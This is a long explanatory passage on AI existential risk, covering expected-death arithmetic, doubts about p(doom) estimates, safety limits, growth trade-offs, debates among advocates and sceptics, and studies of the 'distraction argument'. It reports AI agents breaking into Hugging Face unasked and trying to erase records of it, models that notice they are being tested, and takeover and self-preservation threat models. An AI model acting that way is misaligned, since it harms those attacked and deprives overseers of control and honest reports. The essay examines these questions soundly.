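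The figure of 164 million expected deaths is a probability-weighted average of two outcomes, one in which AI kills everyone and one in which it kills no one. Roads, by contrast, kill about the same number of people every year. The calculation also treats all deaths alike, although many victims of an extinction in 2090 haven't been born yet and many people alive today will have died of something else by then. It covers only extinction. A 2 percent chance of a catastrophe that killed 10 percent of humanity, the tournament's threshold, would mean about 16 million expected deaths, and the break-even probability would be ten times higher.

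A government deciding how to spend money also needs to know how much it can reduce each danger. If a road-safety programme would save 10,000 lives, the same money spent on AI would have to lower the probability of extinction by about 1 in 820,000 to prevent as many expected deaths. The government can count crashes, but nobody can observe such a small change in the probability of extinction.

### Are the estimates good enough to use?

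Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments shouldn't base policy on such numbers at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that the estimates rest on personal judgement, and that expressing it as a number makes it look more exact than it is. An insurer can calculate a probability from many similar past cases, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from a theory of how asteroids move, but no theory of that kind exists for AI.

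A good record at forecasting doesn't solve this problem. Suppose two forecasters estimate the chances of events that each have a true chance of 1 in 10,000, and one gives that figure while the other always says 1 percent. Under a standard scoring rule that squares the error, the second loses about one ten-thousandth of a point each time an event doesn't happen, so it would take an enormous number of questions to show that her estimates are a hundred times too high. Growiec and Prettner mention, in connection with Metaculus, that forecasters also have an incentive to predict that humanity will survive, because nobody would be left to score them if they were wrong.

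Breaking the probability into steps doesn't make it much firmer. Growiec and Prettner calculate the chance of doom, by which they mean extinction or permanent disempowerment, as

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, p₂ that it then takes over the important decisions, p₃ that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, and p₄ that goals without such a conflict later go wrong and nobody can correct them. If all four are 50 percent, the result is 19 percent. If all four are 25 percent, the result is under 3 percent, though someone who was guessing could hardly tell 25 percent from 50. Growiec and Prettner say that, to their knowledge, nobody has asked experts for these four numbers, and they offer their own only as illustrations.

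The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government that spends nothing on the danger because it lacks a reliable estimate acts exactly like one that is confident the probability is negligible. This is a good reply to anyone who treats an unreliable estimate as zero, but it doesn't make the estimates more reliable, and governments have other ways to decide. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones. Better protection against cyberattacks might qualify, but a ban on advanced AI wouldn't, so the case for the most expensive proposals still depends on the disputed estimates.

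### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Multiplying probabilities by stakes leads to strange conclusions when the stakes have no limit. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward tomorrow. You don't believe him, but unless you are completely certain he won't deliver, he can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has positive expected value. Most people conclude that the reasoning is flawed, although philosophers disagree about how. Some propose a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. Others would ignore probabilities below some threshold, or say that a promise should become less believable at least as fast as the promised reward grows.

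Critics sometimes dismiss concern about extinction by AI as a case of this mugging. Whether the comparison is fair depends on the numbers used. It is clearly unfair if the chance of extinction is 2 percent, since people take 2 percent chances seriously in ordinary life and would refuse an elevator that fell on one trip in fifty. It is also unfair at 1 in 30 million if we count only people alive today, because the expected toll is then 273 deaths, which is small enough that traffic would be a greater concern.

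The comparison reverses when she also counts people who would otherwise live in the future. Bostrom has estimated that the Earth alone could support 10^16 more human lives. Multiplying that by 1 in 30 million gives about 333 million expected lives lost, nearly four times the road deaths until 2100. Without those future people, the same probability gave fewer expected deaths than two hours of traffic.

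So the comparison depends a lot on whether extinction is worse than the deaths it involves. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it was much worse. He compared peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war destroys humanity's future.

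In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber put a version of Parfit's question to people in Britain and the United States, with a smaller catastrophe that killed 80 percent of humanity. Most people thought extinction was bad and that humanity should prevent it, but only about a quarter agreed with Parfit about which difference was greater. The share rose when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and rose further when they described the lost future as very good. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and so don't usually see extinction as uniquely bad.

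This could mean that people overlook something and correct themselves once somebody points it out, or that a description of paradise is a leading question. Either way, counting only deaths, as in the table above, is closer to how most people reason without prompting. Anyone who wants to include future generations should say so, because including them can change the result by a factor of more than a million.

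### Limits for other dangers

Regulators of other technologies usually set a limit on risk rather than compare it with the danger from traffic. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats an industrial risk to a member of the public as intolerable above about 1 in 10,000 a year, and as broadly acceptable below about 1 in a million a year. Between those levels, operators have to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

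Since extinction would kill everyone, the yearly risks in the table can be compared directly with these limits. The AI experts' estimate and the graduates' 2 percent are both above the upper limit, while the graduates' answer in odds is far below the lower one. The superforecasters' 1 in 19,000 falls between the limits, so the operator would have to keep making the system safer, even though this risk was a smaller problem than traffic by the expected-death calculation. Road deaths worldwide amount to a yearly risk of about 1 in 6,900, which is also above the British upper limit, but the limit doesn't apply to driving. People have long accepted more danger from things they choose to do than from a factory next door.

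Limits for accidents with many victims are stricter. The Executive considers an accident that kills fifty or more people intolerable if the chance of it is more than 1 in 5,000 a year at a single site. A common way to extend such a rule is to lower the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. For 8.2 billion deaths, that would give a limit of about 1 in 820 billion a year, which no estimate in the table meets. Nobody wrote the rule with human extinction in mind, and no developer could show compliance with such a limit. Aircraft makers, who have to show that catastrophic failures are extremely improbable (less than about one in a billion flight hours), can at least test the parts and add up the known failure rates. The lack of such data for AI is also the basis of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, but here it counts against the developer, because in most safety regulation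 the company has to show that its product is safe enough before people are exposed to it.

### How much risk would growth justify?

Safety limits are based mainly on harm, but advanced AI might also make people much richer. Economists have therefore asked how large a chance of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth.

Suppose AI would multiply everyone's consumption by k for good, but with probability δ it would kill everyone at once. Let u be the value of a year of life, with extinction counting as zero. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − δ) × u(k) is greater than u(1), so the largest acceptable risk is

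δ* = 1 − u(1)/u(k)

Suppose also that a year of life today is worth six times what a person consumes in it. Economists infer ratios of about this size from what people will pay to avoid danger. Each increase in consumption may add less value than the last, with no limit on the total (u = 6 + ln k), or the total may approach a ceiling because money can do only so much for a person (u = 7 − 1/k).

| Consumption rises | Largest acceptable risk, no ceiling | Largest acceptable risk, with a ceiling |
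|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10% | 8% |
| 50 times | 39% | 14% |
| Without limit | 100% | 14% |

If wellbeing can rise without limit as people get richer, large enough riches justify almost any risk of death, a result that resembles Pascal's mugging. But growth beyond a certain point justifies no further risk if wellbeing has a ceiling. Charles Jones of Stanford found this dependence in a fuller model in 2024. Growiec and Prettner likewise find that the gains from growth can outweigh the loss from extinction only if wellbeing has no ceiling, and even then their planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk. Their model also allows extinction to come long after an AI takeover, whereas Jones treats it as a single gamble at the start. In some of their cases, a planner who couldn't eliminate the risk would prefer not to build the technology.

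Even in this example, the highest acceptable risk is 14 percent, which may seem shockingly high. The calculation gives no value to future generations, and it compares only taking the gamble with refusing it forever. With the same numbers, a society that could pay to make AI safer should be willing to give up about 11 percent of its consumption every year to remove a 2 percent risk of extinction. To remove a risk a million times smaller, a person who consumes $10,000 worth of goods a year should pay about a tenth of a cent.

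Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) compares the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic. He estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its GDP in reduced economic activity to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. If the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, he argues, a similar effort could be worthwhile. Most of his calculations support spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year, even without counting future generations. Growiec and Prettner call current spending on AI safety alarmingly low. Both arguments depend on the spending actually reducing the risk, which would be hard to check because AI has no equivalent of the weekly death figures that officials used to judge pandemic measures.

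## How do advocates and sceptics argue over plausibility and timing?

People who argue in public about AI catastrophe disagree about whether it could happen and when, and they often slide from one question to the other. They seldom use a formula. Most hold roughly one of four positions. Some think catastrophe is probable and near. Others think it is plausible and needs preparation now, though nobody can date it. Some sceptics call it implausible or far off. Other sceptics argue that AI will spread slowly, like other technologies, and that the debate starts from wrong assumptions. Several well-known people fit more than one position, and a few have changed their minds.

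### Probable and near

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the starkest case for catastrophe in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers train a modern AI by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what aims it will end up with. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those aims to differ from the ones its makers wanted, much as evolution favoured ancestors who had many children yet produced people who use contraception. They argue that a superintelligence with such aims would take energy and materials for its own purposes, including what people need to live, and that people couldn't stop it and wouldn't survive to try again.

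Nearly all of Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence is in a conditional claim, that if someone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone dies. They are much less sure when this would happen. They argue that an outcome can be easier to predict than the route to it. Anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt, for example, but nobody can predict where each molecule will go. They think disaster may be near because they separately believe that companies may build such a system soon. A reader could accept the conditional claim and still expect no disaster this century, because she thinks the technology is further off or expects governments to forbid it, as Yudkowsky and Soares want.

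Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, reached a far bigger audience when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a thread on X. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes the line that spread, that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In that line, Coxon reports other people's belief that AI could do this, without giving a probability.

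Coxon's interviews give different dates for different events. He told CNN that today's models pose no risk of extinction, because the worst they can do is hack into something and perhaps damage infrastructure. TVN24's *Odszedł z giganta i alarmuje. "Zaistnieje ryzyko, że wszyscy możemy wyginąć"*, a Polish report on the same interview, says that a phase in which extinction becomes a risk may come soon. He told the Wall Street Journal that in many of the most aggressive scenarios things could be out of control by the end of 2027. So the danger could begin within months, people could lose control the following year, and the deaths could come by 2030, but each of these events could happen without leading to the next.

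Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI pursue the aims people intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. That figure is a minimum, and someone could give it while thinking survival much more likely. His forecast also extends about six years beyond Coxon's.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI forecaster, guessed in his statement to a Senate subcommittee, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, that there was about a 50 percent chance that AI companies would automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028. His estimate is for the automation, not for a catastrophe, though he fears what would follow, with humans reduced to something like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs.

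### Plausible, with no agreed date

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 mentions no date, probability or remedy. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent this century could sign it alongside someone who put it at 90 percent within twenty years. That helped the Center gather so many famous names, but it also makes the signatures poor evidence of how likely or how near the signatories thought extinction was.

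The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, though they were improving in relevant ways, such as working for longer by themselves. It also noted that experts differ widely on how likely such an escape is. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may commit to measures that don't work if they act early but may be too late if they wait for proof.

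Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly revised his view of the timing. He signed the 2023 statement but thought that year's proposals for a pause made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei (2026) argues that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. Slowing down to study their dangers, he says, would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now wants companies to improve their models more slowly.

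Two things changed Amodei's mind. AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over "the entire internet" with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a catastrophe by the threshold Saeri and colleagues gave their expert panel (more than 100 billion dollars in losses), but it would fall far short of the forecasting tournament's threshold, since it might not kill anyone. The 6 to 12 months refers to the botnet, not to human extinction.

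Amodei hopes that slowing down would give researchers "an extra year or two" to study current models, which he calls a gold mine of insight. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with him most on this point. They expect that methods which work on weak systems will fail on the first one strong enough to take over, when there is no second chance. If they are right, the extra time would help very little, but it could help a great deal if lessons carry over from one generation of models to the next, as Amodei believes.

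In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on what developers and governments do, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He thinks the right choices can make it very small. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

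The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accepts the danger but finds the proposed remedy absurdly small. He had compared Amodei's first proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only sensible thing is to stop the car. Anthropic then offered, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Häggström (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have described the car as slowing only to 85 km/h.

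### What Hinton meant by "maybe a year"

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, spoke to reporters on 16 September 2026 after a closed briefing for members of Congress. Asked how much time Congress had left, he said "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He also said that researchers used to predict superintelligence was 30 or 50 years away, that predictions had since fallen to 10 or 20 years, and that many researchers now say only a few years.

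Some outlets ran these remarks together. The Turkish outlet Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* puts "maybe a year" straight after the forecast for superintelligence, so Hinton seems to expect superintelligence in about a year. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi's *AI-യെ നിയന്ത്രണ വിധേയമാക്കണോ?* (2026) says he warned that AI could bypass human control within a year. The headline of the South Korean broadcaster SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026) makes much the same claim, though the article correctly explains that he meant the time Congress had left. The headline of Fourlis's Greek article, *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), correctly gave his estimate as perhaps a year to set limits.

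The deadline for action can come well before the danger itself. If superintelligence were three years away and a law took two years to pass and come into force, lawmakers would have one year left to start. Hinton said only that AI now designs better AI and will get out of control unless people slow it down, so it is hard to tell how he arrived at a one-year deadline. His deadline is also almost impossible to check. If September 2027 comes with no new law and no disaster, it will still be unclear whether he was wrong or Congress has missed its chance.

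Hinton has also revised his expectations. When he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, he said he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years or more away.

### Implausible, or far away

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. The comparison is mostly about timing, since Mars could conceivably become overcrowded one day but nobody has landed there yet. He made it when AI could do little more than recognise images and speech, so it is better read as history than as a comment on current systems.

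Ng gave a different reason in late 2023, when he wrote that he had asked people who feared extinction how AI would cause it and found their answers vague and hard to assess. This objection concerns the plausibility of the danger, so it would still apply if human-level AI arrived tomorrow.

On timing, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, argues that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, don't understand the physical world well enough to reach human-level intelligence, so researchers will need a different approach. Alliancy, a French business publication, reported in September 2026 that he still believes this. On plausibility, he argues that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers will decide which drives a machine has. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, describes LeCun's probability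 of catastrophe as effectively zero, but lists the post he cites for it as "P(doom) < 1%". A probability of 0.9 percent would fit that label, yet it would be higher than the typical superforecaster's estimate in the tournament.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shares LeCun's doubts about language models. In September 2026 the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported that he disputed claims that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, amounted to AGI. Yet in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems. He fears that people will give unreliable AI too much power or use it to do harm, which could happen long before AGI. Lists of "AI sceptics" that include both him and Ng confuse doubts about what AI can do with doubts about whether it is dangerous.

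### Slow, like electricity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the critics of extinction probabilities, set out their broader view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to major technologies such as electricity or the internet. They divide technological change into stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and organisations slowly rearrange their work around them. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines as well as replace the steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades for similar reasons, with the slowest progress where mistakes are most dangerous, as in hospitals.

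They also argue that this slowness makes a takeover less likely. An organisation would hand important decisions to an AI only after it had proved reliable in less important ones, and firms that skipped this step would lose money or get into trouble with regulators. People would therefore have many chances to notice a system with bad aims before it had much power.

The Hugging Face break-in poses a problem for this argument, because the agents broke in without their target having adopted them. AI companies also face the fewest obstacles to using AI, and Kokotajlo told the Senate that AIs already write almost all the code at the leading ones. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that research also needs experiments, computing power and data from the outside world, so fast coding doesn't make everything fast. The two sides still disagree about whether a system could become dangerous inside a company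 before the slower pace of the outside world could hold it back.

The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a list of points they agreed on. They agreed that nobody has yet solved the problem of giving AI the aims its makers intend, and that AI able to do everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived within the next decade. Much of their disagreement is about whether such AI will arrive that soon.

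### "It isn't soon, so it isn't real"

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered Ng in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start on a solution. He also thought the Mars comparison ignored how heavily companies were spending to build human-level AI. He likened this to planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe on arrival.

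Russell is right that a danger can be real even if it is far off. But his comparison with an asteroid only persuades people who already agree that the danger is coming, and no one can calculate whether an AI catastrophe will happen, as astronomers can for an asteroid impact.

A late date can still be a good reason to do less now, since early work may turn out to be useless. Amodei's remark about bacteria makes this argument. In 2023 he took the danger seriously but thought there was nothing suitable to study yet. Whether it was wise to wait depends on what needed preparing. Research on how powerful models behave may have had to wait until they existed, but international agreements take years to negotiate and don't require such models.

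### "It cannot be ruled out"

John Kennedy of Louisiana, the only Republican at Hinton's briefing, said that even a 1 percent chance of AI becoming a superior species that endangers humanity would be enough to take it seriously, SBS reports. This is a respectable argument if the chance is about 1 percent, which is close to the break-even point with road deaths. But people often make the weaker claim that nobody can prove the chance is zero, which is true of most things. Ng wrote in 2023 that he also couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth wouldn't lead aliens to find us and wipe us out.

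Saying that a danger "cannot be ruled out" shifts the burden of proof to the other side. Whether that is fair depends on the decision being made. A company that wants to release a new system knows more about it than anyone else and will profit from it, so regulators can reasonably ask it to show the system is safe, as they do with aircraft makers. But a government that wants to halt all advanced AI research should have to show that the danger is more than possible, because the halt would certainly do some harm.

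The argument that a catastrophe can't be ruled out can also be made against delaying AI, because nobody can rule out that millions of people would die as a result of a long delay. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his own father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Since both sides can say "you can't rule it out", they still have to compare how likely the two outcomes are.

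### "It sounds like science fiction"

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei complained that some people who warned about AI had used "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and had called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that using labels such as "quasi-religious" is an attack by association. He is right about the label, because a forecast can resemble a film and still be correct, and the films may have borrowed the idea from scientists. Amodei's objection about missing evidence is legitimate, but he could have made it without mentioning religion.

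The comparison to science fiction is also becoming less useful as an insult. Cumhuriyet reports that Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, called the events at Hugging Face "a complete science-fiction scenario", meaning that it had really happened. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon says much the same about models that recognise when someone is testing them, which he now regards as a routine part of the job.

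### "They profit from the fear"

Company heads who call their own product dangerous may be advertising its power. They may also want rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a share sale around the time Amodei called for a slowdown. It adds that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him while their companies kept investing in stronger models. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, some of Coxon's critics consider his resignation part of a coordinated campaign for regulation that would favour the biggest firms. Coxon says he decided on his own to leave and only then asked people in AI safety for advice.

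The suspicion fits Coxon badly in one respect, because he gave up money by leaving when he did. Mint reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months, and staff have to stay for six before they own any of their shares. Sceptics have interests too. Jensen Huang admired Coxon's courage but condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible. He runs Nvidia, which might sell fewer chips in a slowdown.

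It is fair to ask about a speaker's motives when people have to take the speaker's word. Outsiders cannot check what Coxon's colleagues told him in private, so it matters that several people in the field supported him under their own names, including Hubinger and his Anthropic colleague Samuel Marks, whose reply appears in LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026). But most of the argument about superintelligence is public, and readers can judge whether its steps hold up without knowing who would get rich from them. Tobacco companies' profits were a reason to check their claims about cancer, but the claims were wrong because of what smoking does to lungs.

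### Which sceptical arguments depended on weaker machines

Some reasons for doubt that were sound in 2023 are now outdated because they were based on what AI systems couldn't do at the time, but other reasons never depended on those limits.

| Sceptical argument | Did it depend on weaker AI? | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI only answers questions and can't act by itself | Yes | OpenAI's agents attacked a company nobody had told them to attack |
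| AI can't deceive people in any serious way | Yes | The same agents tried to erase the record of what they had done |
| AI can't help to build better AI | Yes | AIs write almost all the code at leading companies, according to Kokotajlo, but don't yet do the whole research process |
| Language models will never reach human-level intelligence | Partly | Still disputed; LeCun and Marcus haven't changed their minds |
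| A machine will have only the drives that engineers give it | Partly | Agents have pursued targets nobody chose, but specialists disagree about what that implies for stronger systems |
| Technology spreads slowly through society | No | Still a serious argument about jobs and institutions, weaker for harms that need nobody's cooperation |
| Nobody has shown how *everyone* would die | No | Unaffected by anything that happened in 2026 |
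| Probabilities of extinction are guesswork | No | Unaffected |

The table shows that anyone who dismissed the danger in 2023 only because chatbots couldn't *do* anything needs a new reason. Narayanan and Kapoor don't need one, because they expected AI's abilities to improve and based their case on what happens afterwards. None of this proves the danger is real, since agents that can break into a company's servers are a long way from being able to kill eight billion people, as Coxon himself told CNN.

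### Why specialists still disagree

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of whom were academics, and found two broad outlooks. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control, and they tended to agree that its catastrophic risks are overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs". Others saw future AI as an agent that will develop drives such as self-preservation.

The people who worried least also knew least about the ideas behind the warnings. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent of Field's respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it, but in the results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity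 with the research than from disagreement with it.

The evidence for that is thin. The correlation between knowing the term and calling catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than people), 15 percent thought we can always switch AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But the 15 percent must be about four people, too few to make the gap strong evidence.

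Field emailed 1,090 people and about one in ten replied. People who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply. Judging by the percentages and averages, the respondents probably included only seven or eight safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. These researchers knew the vocabulary and were very worried, so even a few could have strengthened the correlation between the two.

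Concern could also come before familiarity, since someone who already fears AI has a reason to read about it and will learn the terms by doing so. In a small experiment within his survey, Field gave each participant one of four passages at random, including a warning by Russell and an ordinary news article that didn't mention AGI, then asked for their opinions again. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. If ignorance were the main cause of low concern, a clear explanation should have raised concern at least a little. But only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 per passage, and a few minutes' reading is a weak treatment, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

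Many of his respondents can't be classed simply as believers or sceptics. Forty-two percent agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19 percent agreed with both. They may have been thinking of disasters that don't need AGI, or have felt that worrying is a job for specialists.

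The Forecasting Research Institute tested the effect of much longer exposure to the arguments. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, to argue for about eight weeks. By the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Neither group had moved much towards the other. The sceptics had by then heard the arguments at length from people who believed them, so their continued doubt counts against the idea that doubt is mostly ignorance.

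When the researchers asked about the next thousand years instead, the gap nearly closed, with the sceptics giving a 30 percent chance that AI would severely harm humanity and the worried group giving 40 percent. This question also covered more outcomes, including large falls in population and very low wellbeing, so the figures for the two periods aren't strictly comparable. Most of these sceptics expected the world to change more slowly and thought that people would have time to respond, but they evidently didn't find the danger absurd.

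## Does fear of a future catastrophe crowd out present concerns or lead to action?

Some critics think that talk of extinction by AI does harm whether or not the danger is real. According to this "distraction argument", people, newspapers and parliaments can attend to only so much, and a story about the end of humanity takes attention away from harms that AI is already doing. The argument is appealing partly because "AI may kill everyone" will nearly always make a stronger headline than "software rejects older job applicants".

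Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries race to build it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It adds that the idea lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. A company could reasonably prefer a hearing about superintelligence to one about bias, labour or privacy, because nobody can yet inspect a superintelligence. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey and later regretted it, calls vague talk of extinction a "smokescreen".

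*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* applies the argument internationally. It suggests that rich countries may try to reduce future suffering while ignoring people who are suffering now, and cites the misinformation campaigns Kenya faced even before chatbots.

People can accept the distraction argument and still think extinction is possible. Someone might put the chance at 2 percent but believe that talking about it delays a privacy law without lowering the risk. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price replies by asking why people shouldn't care about both. Whether they can is partly a question for psychologists.

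### A finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber popularised the idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that when they worry more about one danger they worry less about others. Some early evidence came from Argentine farmers, who worried less about politics as they worried more about the climate. The economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen later found that when unemployment rose in an American state, people there searched Google more for "unemployment" and less for "global warming".

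The Covid-19 pandemic was a much harder test, because if worry were limited, a new disease killing thousands of people a day should have used up a lot of it. But Darrick Evensen and colleagues questioned the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. In 2023 Matthew Sisco, Weber herself and others reported that people had paid less attention to climate change as they paid more to the virus, but that worry about the two tended to rise together. Perhaps frightening news makes people more anxious in general.

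The evidence for a limited pool of attention is better than the evidence for a limited pool of worry. Kahn and Kotchen's result fits this, since Google searches measure attention. This evidence doesn't support the critics' claim about what individuals fear, but their claim about newspapers and parliaments may still hold, because a front page has limited space even if its readers' capacity for worry has no limit.

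### What happened when people read about extinction

The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. In 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people recruited on Prolific, none of whom took part twice. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

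Participants were in four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about catastrophe, one about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and one about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in topic.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi focus on three ratings for each outcome: whether AI would or could cause it, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it occurred. The table gives the estimated effects of the catastrophe headlines. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests, because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance and chance alone would produce three or four "significant" results at the usual 5 percent level.

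| What people rated | Study and scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Significant after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
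| Likelihood of immediate harms | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harms | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | No, but only just |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

An effect of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point and the rest not changing. That is modest, but it came from only five headlines. Nearly all the effects on views of immediate harms are positive, whereas they should be negative if worry about catastrophe displaced worry about present harms. In Study 3, people in every group also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They expected the two to have about equal impact, which is odd given that one of them is the end of humanity.

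Only the −0.42 in Study 2 supports the distraction argument. Participants who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter somewhat less, as you might expect if a bias scandal seems minor compared with extinction. The effect didn't recur in Study 3, which had more participants. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points out of ten, which could easily be chance, though a small effect remains possible.

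A more basic limit of the experiments is that participants rated each danger separately, so they never had to choose between them and could give all of them a nine. The distraction argument is about choices, such as which story an editor runs or which bill a committee hears first. The three main ratings also measure beliefs about what AI will do, which are related to worry but distinct from it. And a few minutes of reading may be a poor substitute for three years of news, whose effect could build up or wear off. The data support little more than Hoes's claim, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

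### Headlines, money and laws

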